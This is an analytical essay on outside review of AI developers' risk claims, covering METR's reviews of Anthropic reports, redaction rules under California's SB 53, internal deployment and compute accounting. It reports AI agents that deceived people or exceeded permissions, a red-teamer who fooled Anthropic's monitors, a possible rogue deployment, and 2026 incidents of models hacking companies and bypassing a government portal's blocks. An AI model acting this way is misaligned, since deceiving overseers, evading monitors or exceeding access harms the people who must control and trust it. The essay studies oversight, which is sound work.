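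### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two ways for outsiders to examine a safety claim. In a confirmatory assessment, the reviewer works within the developer's approach by repeating its tests, examining their design, or following its argument from the evidence to the conclusion. This resembles the hard look and the auditor's test of a method. In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods, which is closer to making a fresh decision.

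METR has done both. Its first full review of a developer's risk argument was largely confirmatory. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models autonomously taking harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR a draft in August 2025, and the report and METR's review both came out in October.

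METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access for the time. METR received the full text of the report, a draft of an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. It also had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. For example, Anthropic was asked to confirm that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests.

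The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Its argument relied partly on that reasoning, which such pressure can make misleading. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who accepted it without asking for details would have left a mistake in the argument.

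METR was less able to check the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, so it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

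METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought a model might learn to hide bad intentions without writing them down, and that Anthropic was too confident that its alignment tests still worked if the model recognised them as tests. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. The counts fell partly because Anthropic revised its report, although METR also added some new issues. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication and made no changes to it.

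### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. In the spring of 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

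The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

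Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. According to the original version of the review, which METR (2026) recommends that readers use, Anthropic had miscounted, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct the count in a revised report. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the other four, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers is risky even when everyone is honest, because it can correct mistakes in only one direction.

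METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Under a hard look, Anthropic's argument would therefore have failed and been sent back for more work, even though METR's own assessment supported the conclusion.

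Later events were better evidence here than they would be for Mythos 5, because people would probably notice a model that could automate a whole field. If a reviewer began with a 10 percent suspicion and thought that such an ability, if real, had an 80 percent chance of becoming public by then, hearing nothing would lower the suspicion to about 2 percent. METR (2026) used similar reasoning in a March review of the same model's sabotage risk, and said it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use. But this evidence is available only after a release, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

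### A fresh assessment at four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR started from its own question rather than a developer's argument. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored them.

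METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. To assess motive, it looked at how agents had behaved during difficult tasks, and found that they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. METR was not aware of agents doing anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

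To judge models' opportunity to misbehave, METR relied partly on the work of one of its researchers inside Anthropic, who played the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that current models, which need written reasoning for hard tasks, would have great difficulty evading the monitors.

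It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change in the coming months. A company's own report on a single new model would not normally assess this risk, because it depends on every model and monitoring system in use inside the company.

A fresh assessment may still defer to the companies it covers. The companies could not veto the public report, whereas Anthropic had been able to veto METR's review of its research-automation argument. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the project without the public finding out. METR also says that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, as it did with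 its later Hugging Face report.

### When should reviewers defer?

The best argument for deferring to the developer is that its staff usually know more. They trained the model, ran the tests and saw which results looked strange. Outsiders may also lack the necessary specialists. METR did not investigate in depth whether automated AI research is a good early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It would have had the same problem if it had reviewed the CB-2 decision by itself.

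Deference also keeps responsibility clear. If a release depended on a reviewer's agreement, a company could blame the reviewer when something went wrong, and the reviewer might become too cautious to approve anything. This is a good reason for letting the company decide, but not for keeping the reviewer's opinion secret. The reviewer could publish a disagreement and leave the company to answer it.

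The argument against deference is that the company makes money from releasing its models. The business judgment rule protects directors less when they have a conflict of interest, and Delaware courts can then require them to prove that a deal was fair. An ordinary desire for profit does not count as a conflict, because shareholders want profits too. But the people who could die in an attack with a new biological weapon did not choose Anthropic's managers and do not share in its revenue, so the usual reason for trusting directors does not apply to them.

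Requiring a second judgment can also delay more safe models. Suppose the company and an outside reviewer each recognise 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of safe ones. If both must clear a model before release, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will miss only 4 percent of dangerous models, compared with 20 percent for the company alone, but they will hold up 36 percent of safe ones.

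The improvement depends on the reviewer and the company making unrelated mistakes. A reviewer who rereads the company's own test results will tend to repeat its mistakes, which is the main weakness of purely confirmatory work. For this kind of reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's.

A hard look seems the right minimum for any important threshold decision, because it exposes gaps in the argument without requiring the reviewer to know more than the company does. A fresh assessment is worth the extra work when a mistake could be catastrophic and the model is close to a threshold, as Anthropic said Mythos 5 was. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, similarly suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near one might benefit from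 independent methods too.

### Should developers have to declare their assumptions?

Either kind of review is easier if the company has written down what its conclusion depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and that outside experts review the justifications. This would add to a safety case, because the company's argument may omit the assumptions that most need checking.

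For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions: that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that its tests are good substitutes for the dangerous task, and that its testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They do not see how anyone could currently do so for AI systems that act on their own, because such systems might find routes to harm that no human would consider.

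The second assumption is stricter than it sounds, because a failed test is reassuring only if nobody could carry out the dangerous task without the ability the test measures. Poor open-ended thinking in Mythos 5 would rule out CB-2 only if a weapons team needed the model for that work, and a team with imaginative scientists of its own might not. Passing a substitute test does not prove danger either, so the generalists' success in the plant exercise could not by itself show that the model had crossed the threshold.

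Assumptions about safeguards belong on the list too. Anthropic considers the risk from CB-1 capabilities low partly because it has filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A reader would naturally assume that the filters covered everyone outside the company. If Anthropic had been required to declare where its filters were running, a reviewer could have checked the claim against the company's systems and might have found the gap sooner.

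The penalty is the most contentious part of the proposal. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to be able to halt development if a company can't adequately justify its assumptions, but they also say that many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. A regulator who applied the rule strictly might therefore have to stop most frontier development now. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much bigger decision than a disclosure rule. A company facing a halt would also have a strong incentive to overstate how certain its justifications are.

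Developers could start with disclosure alone. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic say more clearly which pieces of evidence would change its conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. For Mythos 5, this would mean stating in advance what result in the plant exercise, or in a larger repeat of it, would persuade Anthropic that the model had crossed CB-2.

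## What do trade secrets and security concerns keep from reviewers?

A developer can't always state its assumptions in public. If Anthropic listed the exact skills that a weapons team would still lack when using Mythos 5, such a team could use the list to decide whom to recruit. Companies also withhold material for other reasons, some much better than others. Even a good reason to keep a passage from the public may not justify keeping it from a reviewer who has passed a background check and signed a confidentiality agreement.

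### Reasons for withholding

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar test, and adds that others must not be able to work the information out easily by legitimate means. A developer's training method would normally qualify, but the dates on a release checklist probably would not, since a rival could not build a better model by learning that the safety team had two days to read the test results. The developer might lose customers if those dates were published, but only because of bad publicity.

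A company can show a trade secret to an outsider under a confidentiality agreement without losing legal protection. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, firms that test their security, and potential buyers. A company therefore has good reason to keep trade secrets from the public and from reviewers who also work for a competitor, but protecting them is a poor reason to refuse every reviewer.

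The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. One example is a biological threat model, which sets out how an attacker might make a weapon and where an AI system could help. A confidentiality agreement is less reassuring here, because a leak would harm the public and nobody could undo it. A company can reasonably show even vetted reviewers only what they need. A biologist judging whether the company tested the right laboratory steps needs the threat model, but someone checking whether a committee met before the release does not.

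Details of safeguards are sensitive for a similar reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic handled weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. In the public version of its report, Anthropic disclosed that monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It left the specifics to the unredacted version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Future models learn from public web pages, so a published weakness could teach a model how to avoid its monitors. This concern does not apply to a reviewer who reads the details in an office.

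Personal data, such as employees' names and customers' conversations, should usually stay out of public reports. Reviewers can often work with job titles or code numbers instead, but they need names to interview the people involved.

Reviewers can be excluded when material is classified or export-controlled. They need a security clearance to see classified material. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, so a reviewer's nationality may matter. Sometimes even the developer can't see the evidence. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic said that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested its models for nuclear risks but shared only high-level results and guidance with the company. A private reviewer at Anthropic's offices therefore could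 not have checked those tests.

Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold relevant evidence, but legal exposure can be. In the United States, a company that shows an outsider its lawyers' confidential advice generally gives up the right to keep that advice out of court, so it has a fair reason to withhold the advice from a reviewer. Attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If a lawyer wrote a memo about a skipped test, the company could withhold the memo and still tell the reviewer that staff skipped the test.

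### A safety report, line by line

Suppose a developer's report concludes that its new model, with safeguards on, gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The conclusion rests on six lines, and the company may have a reason to remove something from each.

| Line in the full report | Reason for removal | What the company removes | Can the public still check the conclusion? |
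|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the model did no better than novices with the internet at three named laboratory steps | Information hazard | The names of the steps | Partly. The result is visible, but the steps may be the wrong ones |
| Staff trained the tested version with a new method, which the report describes | Trade secret | The method | Mostly, if the company confirms that it tested the version it released |
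| The filter missed 4 percent of harmful requests, nearly all written in one particular style | Safeguard details | The style, and the fact that the misses shared one | No. An attacker who knew the style might get through almost every time |
| A named virologist graded the answers | Personal data | The name | Partly. The company could still state the grader's qualifications and financial interests |
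| A government laboratory ran its own test with classified material | Classified information | The result | No, except for the fact that the test took place |
| Two testers asked for another week and a manager refused | Embarrassment or legal exposure | The whole line | No. Readers would not know that the testing might be incomplete |

A vetted reviewer with the right expertise could examine every line except the one about the government's test, which would require a clearance. The public loses little if the company removes the training method, but could lose a lot if it removes the last line, which it has no good reason to do.

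The third line shows how a redaction can mislead even when every remaining word is true. A reader who sees only the 4 percent figure would assume that each request an attacker sends has a 1 in 25 chance of getting past the filter. The company could correct this impression, without helping attackers, by adding that the failures were concentrated in one style of request.

### How sensitive are records of decisions?

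Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of each source that a compliance reviewer might use. They give their highest rating to test results, system logs, monitoring tools and model weights. They rate approval emails, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and process documents and internal reports as low. These ratings are for typical documents, but an internal report on a biology test would be more sensitive than one on a staffing change.

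Much of the evidence about whether a company followed its own procedures is less sensitive than evidence about its models. A company might reasonably refuse to let a reviewer copy its model weights, but it would need a more specific argument for withholding the date a committee approved a release. It could usually black out the technical passages in the committee's minutes and leave the names of the tests, the objections and the vote visible.

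There are exceptions. Homewood and colleagues also give the highest rating to internal message threads and to walkthroughs in which a reviewer watches staff work. Both are among the best sources for judging whether staff took a review seriously, but they contain harmless remarks that are hard to separate from technical details.

### Does letting reviewers in create security risks?

Each additional person who can see a secret could leak it, and each additional computer that holds it could be hacked. Homewood and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence for this concern, but both are weaker than they look.

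*Third-party induced cyber incidents—much ado about nothing?* (Michel Benaroch, 2021) counts 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The third parties include outside providers of all kinds, such as firms that host a company's data or supply its software, so the count doesn't show how many incidents reviewers caused. Even if reviewers had caused all of them, that would be about 12 a year among thousands of public companies, although companies don't disclose every incident.

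The second is the 2019 theft of data from Capital One, a US bank. According to Homewood and colleagues, an insider at Amazon Web Services, which hosted the bank's data, noticed a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later exploited it. But in *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, says Paige Thompson built a tool to scan Amazon accounts for faulty settings and used what it found to download data from more than 30 organisations. She had worked for Amazon as an engineer but left years before the hack, according to The Chronicle's *Ex-Amazon worker convicted in massive Capital One hack*.

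Neither account mentions a compliance review, so on this evidence Capital One is a poor example of the danger reviewers pose. The case may even support reviews, since a competent one might have found the faulty setting before Thompson did. The theft affected more than 100 million customers and cost the bank $270 million in fines and settlements.

Giving outside reviewers access can create security risks. In 2017, The Guardian reported that hackers had broken into the email system of Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting firms that audit most large companies. Deloitte said the attack had affected very few clients. In a related case among AI developers, Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. Nobody leaked a secret, but dividing the work between two organisations made it easier for each to assume that the other had closed the connection.

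The choice of reviewer affects the risk. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for handling sensitive information but low on knowledge of frontier AI. They rate specialist evaluation organisations such as METR highly on knowledge of frontier AI but only medium on handling sensitive information. A company can therefore have a real security reason to prefer an accounting firm, which may also ask fewer difficult questions. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two kinds of reviewer, which would add expertise but also give more people access.

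Reviewers can also reduce risk by finding weaknesses, as METR and Redwood did in OpenAI's monitoring system. Nobody has measured whether reviews of AI companies prevent more security failures than they cause. The answer probably depends on how reviewers get access, since reading a document on the company's premises creates less risk than taking a copy home.

### Justified and convenient redactions look the same

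When a paragraph is blacked out "for security reasons," readers can't tell whether it contained instructions for bypassing a filter or an admission that nobody had tested the filter. They would have to read the text to judge whether the redaction was justified, and if it was, letting them read it would defeat the redaction's purpose.

Anthropic, for example, disclosed weaknesses in its monitoring but withheld the details. It deserves credit for the disclosure, and its reason for withholding the details makes sense. According to the commentary on the August report, the decision was reasonable but left a notable extra gap in transparency. Readers know that monitoring was simple to disable, but not whether an AI agent could have done it alone or would have needed an employee's password. They can't infer the answer from Anthropic's reason, because the company could have given the same one in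 either case.

US courts have faced this problem in disputes over government records. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the government refused to give a law professor reports evaluating how federal agencies managed their staff. Because the professor could not argue effectively about documents he had never read, the appeals court required the government to itemise what it was withholding and justify each part in detail. Judges can also read disputed records privately and decide for themselves. At least in California, AI companies must now give some form of justification for what they withhold from safety reports, but independent reviewers only occasionally get to read the withheld material.

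### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with another law. It does not list embarrassment or fear of lawsuits as grounds for redaction. The law's definitions do not include "trade secret", so a court would probably use the state's general test.

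The developer must also describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A useful description might be "two sentences naming the style of request that the filter missed, removed to protect cybersecurity", which would let an expert ask whether the unnamed style undermines the conclusion. An expert would learn almost nothing from "removed for security reasons", but a company could claim that any further detail would help attackers.

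Requiring developers to keep the unredacted text for five years makes it riskier to lie about a redaction, because a court or investigator could later compare the description with the text. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But keeping the text helps only if someone eventually checks it, and SB 53 does not appoint anyone to do so routinely. The retention period is also short compared with California's new registration law, which requires auditors to keep their own reports for ten years.

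A bigger weakness is that the law only requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A developer that leaves the testers' request for another week out of its summary has not redacted anything, so on a plain reading it would not have to mark or explain the omission, although it could still be liable if the summary was misleading. Companies might therefore prefer a short summary with no visible gaps to a detailed report with many redactions, even though readers would learn more from the detailed report.

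Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a company can be franker in them, but it still chooses what to include.

### A second reader who sees everything

An outsider who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can tell the public whether the redactions are fair without revealing what they cover. Anthropic has let METR do this several times. For the 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR received both kinds of draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, is partly about the redactions for the public version.

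According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had read an earlier version of the report, which contained five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report. It tried to mark where private evidence influenced its conclusions, which helps readers see where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

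A second reader can be more useful by judging each redaction separately. A finding such as "four of the five were necessary, and the fifth hides a weakness in the argument" would put pressure on the company without revealing the redacted text. A general statement that the redactions seemed reasonable would make one bad redaction among several good ones harder to notice. The reader also needs the right to publish objections, because a company that can remove them could hide its misuse of redaction.

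Anthropic's policy requires a second reader only in narrow circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report, and said he would at least ask next time. METR had tested Anthropic's monitors earlier in the year, but that doesn't show whether anyone outside the company had read the withheld passages and agreed that they should stay private.

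The public still has to trust the second reader, who may depend on the company for future access. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving detailed results to governments under confidentiality agreements, so that officials could vouch for a review, as they do with bank examinations. A company can't shut out a government as easily as a nonprofit. But companies may be less candid if they know officials will read what they write. And no second reader can judge material the company left out of both versions.

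### When a company refuses access

When someone withholds evidence they control, a court may assume that it would have hurt their case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy in London took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Nobody could prove what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

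A reviewer could apply the same rule to a developer that refuses to show its records, but a refusal is strong evidence only if an innocent company would seldom refuse. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the records contain a serious breach, and asks to take copies away. If 60 percent of companies without a breach would refuse out of caution, and 80 percent of companies with one would refuse, a refusal raises the reviewer's estimate only to about 13 percent.

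Now suppose the reviewer offers to read the records at the company's offices and take no copies. If only 5 percent of innocent companies would refuse this, compared with 60 percent of companies with a breach, a refusal raises the probability of a breach to 57 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why reviewers should offer a secure way to read the records before they treat a refusal as a bad sign. The offer also has to fit the reason for secrecy, since reading records on site doesn't help a reviewer who lacks a required security clearance. US courts generally don't treat a valid claim of legal privilege as evidence against whoever makes it, and reviewers should probably do the same.

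Financial auditors follow a milder rule. If they can't get enough evidence about part of a company's accounts, they have to qualify their opinion, and if the possible errors could be both serious and widespread, they decline to give one. They don't have to guess what the missing evidence contains. This seems a better default for AI reviews, because a company can't get a clean result by refusing access, and it isn't punished if it had a good reason to refuse. A reviewer could reserve the adverse inference for companies that reject every secure option and won't give a specific reason.

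Either rule should be in the contract before the review begins. Otherwise, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may describe a refusal as a minor limit on scope, in a paragraph few people read.

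## How could anyone show that no model, training run or finding was left out?

A reviewer won't know to ask for a record that the developer left off the list it handed over, whether by choice or by mistake. If the developer instead refuses to show a record, the reviewer at least knows it exists and can mention the refusal in the report.

Financial auditors distinguish between existence, which means that the items a company lists are real (it hasn't invented a sale, for example), and completeness, which means that nothing relevant is missing, such as a hidden loan. An AI developer has much more reason to leave out a bad test result than to invent one, so completeness is usually the more important question about a safety report.

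### Why a random sample can't find a missing record

Random sampling works well for checking that the tests on a list were actually done. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 safety tests, but staff never finished 1 percent of them. If a reviewer draws 299 entries at random, the chance that all of them were finished is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 percent, so the reviewer has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unfinished test. About the same number of draws would be enough for a list of a million tests with the same share unfinished.

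But if the developer also ran 200 tests that it didn't list, the 299 draws can't include any of them, and the reviewer would learn nothing about them even by reading all 10,000 entries.

To test whether a list is complete, auditors start from a different record and check that each item in it appears on the list. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales might take delivery notes from the warehouse and look for the matching invoices. Someone reviewing an AI company could take the log of requests that staff sent to models last month and check that every model in it is on the company's list. If 5 percent of the requests went to an unlisted model, a random sample of 59 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

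This works only if the second record doesn't have the same gap. If staff ran the unlisted model on a separate system that kept no log, the request log would match the list. The reviewer could compare the log with a third record, but that might have the gap too. At some point the reviewer needs either a record that the company can't edit, such as a supplier's invoice, or a physical limit on what the company could have done, such as the number of chips it has.

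### Models that outsiders have never heard of

A developer's list of models can be long. Brundage and colleagues mention versions saved during training, research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, copies that run in a customer's own data centre, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for an abstraction error in which an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved model and treats it as typical.

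Models that stay inside the company are the easiest to miss. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a public release attracts users, researchers, journalists and competitors, any of whom may notice a problem. Internal deployment draws no such scrutiny, so outsiders know only what the company tells them.

An internal model can also be riskier than a public one. Companies sometimes give their own researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs, or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. It may also help build the next public model, so its flaws could affect a product that reviewers examine without knowing the internal model was involved.

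The Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company before outsiders know it exists. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A reviewer who tested every OpenAI model on sale that month would have missed it.

### What the law requires on internal use

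*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California has since introduced some rules, but the public learns little from them. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

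SB 53 also requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months, though it can set another reasonable schedule.

Kwon and Casper identify weaknesses in these rules. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law doesn't define the word. It also doesn't specify which changes to a system require an update between summaries. The state receives the summaries without the underlying test data, and nobody is assigned to check the summaries independently.

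The law requires summaries of assessments but not a list of the models in use. If staff never assessed a model, perhaps because they considered it a minor variant of an older one, the office would receive no summary and would have no list to check for missing models.

The public sees even less. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. From 2027, the office must produce an anonymised annual report on serious incidents, but the law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

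Other laws have similar gaps. New York's RAISE Act makes developers register with the state, which helps officials know whom to ask, but Kwon and Casper note that developers don't have to register their internal systems. A proposed federal law would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they could enforce the law only when a company releases a system. Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, and Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a company might argue that an agent that helps design new models qualifies.

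Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what companies should disclose about models they deploy internally. They suggest disclosing, for example, how long models work without human direction, how many employees can use them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

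Outsiders would learn more from disclosures like these about the models a company chooses to describe, but not whether it described them all. An item on Charnock and colleagues' list that would be more useful for checking this asks companies to report how much of the computing power used to run models internally goes to internal models. A reviewer could compare that figure with the company's total computing power.

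### Accounting for every chip

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Compute accounting takes advantage of this. The reviewer calculates how much work all the company's chips could have done and subtracts the work the company declared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use this method to prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would show that none of its verified work contributed to such a model, and that this work added up to the full capacity of its data centres.

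A fictional company with 100,000 chips would have 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days (100,000 × 90 × 24). Its ledger might look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using released models | 96 | 44% |
| Declared training runs | 62 | 29% |
| Experiments and safety tests | 30 | 14% |
| Staff using models internally | 16 | 7% |
| Idle or under repair | 10 | 5% |
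| Unexplained | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 216 | 100% |

Whether the 2 million unexplained chip-hours are too few to matter, as the company would argue, depends on what the reviewer is looking for. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second in practice, training such a model from scratch would take about 69 million chip-hours. That is almost a third of the company's capacity, so a gap that large would be very hard to overlook.

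But a smaller run could still be important. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours in total, not much more than the unexplained amount. A company could also use 2 million chip-hours to give an existing model new skills or remove its safeguards. SB 53 counts the original training as well as any later changes, so even a small extra run could result in a new frontier model.

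The reviewer also can't be sure that the gap is 2 million chip-hours, because if the metering is uncertain by 2 percent of the total, that figure could be off by 4.3 million in either direction. The gap might be only a metering error, or it might be an undeclared training run, and the reviewer couldn't rule out a run as large as 6 million chip-hours. To rule out a run of 2 million, the unexplained amount and the possible error would have to add up to less than 1 percent of the total.

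Some of the uncertainty arises because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as a gap that a company could exploit. If the fictional company overstated this repeated work by 5 percent of its declared training, it would free about 3 million chip-hours for something else.

The company could also enter the undeclared run under "experiments", and the ledger would still balance. Training and other AI work are hard to tell apart at the chip level because both consist of basic arithmetic. The same survey suggests rerunning part of a declared job to confirm that the company described it correctly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors outside the chips that measure things such as power use, so that a reviewer can compare the pattern with what the declared job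 should produce. Signed records from the chips themselves might eventually reduce the uncertainty further.

Even an exact ledger covers only the computing clusters that the reviewer knows about. If the company rented another 5,000 chips through a subsidiary, they would not appear in the total. A reviewer could look for missing clusters by comparing the company's list of data centres with chip makers' delivery records, cloud providers' invoices and electricity bills. The company can't easily edit these records, but suppliers may need its permission to share them. A supplier that depends on the company for much of its income may also be reluctant to volunteer information that might embarrass it. The method is weaker for a developer such as Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, because fewer outsiders hold relevant records.

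At the two lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors will probably have to trust what the company says about its computing. Level 3 auditors could detect major undisclosed runs if the accounting were good enough, and level 4 auditors could detect fairly small ones. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that audits at these levels could cost several million dollars a year.

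A rough ledger might still be worth having sooner. A company that can't account for a fifth of its computing probably doesn't fully understand what its own staff and AI agents are doing, even if it isn't hiding anything.

### Findings use almost no computing

Compute accounting can't reveal that a company left out a bad finding. A safety test might use 500 chip-hours, about 0.0002 percent of the fictional company's total. Even perfect metering would show only that staff ran the test. If the result was alarming and a manager left it out of the report, the ledger would look the same as if the result had been harmless. Some findings may use no chip-hours at all, such as when an engineer notices something odd while reading a log.

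Two incidents in 2026 show how long a finding can stay out of sight.

| | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's internal agent |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking test | The agent got around blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files |
| When it happened | May | June 18 |
| When the developer found out | End of July | August |
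| When the public found out | September 18 | September 23 |

Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's similar incidents, was running the Gemini test. It told Google about the intrusions at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew, but did not make the intrusions public because it believed the model had done no damage. It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

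OpenAI's agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained access to an Australian government health portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI discovered the access during a review in August and emailed the agency responsible on September 10. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The Australian government was also slow. Its staff checked that inbox only once a day and took five days to alert the country's cyber security centre. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had also failed to detect the breach, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine that failure.

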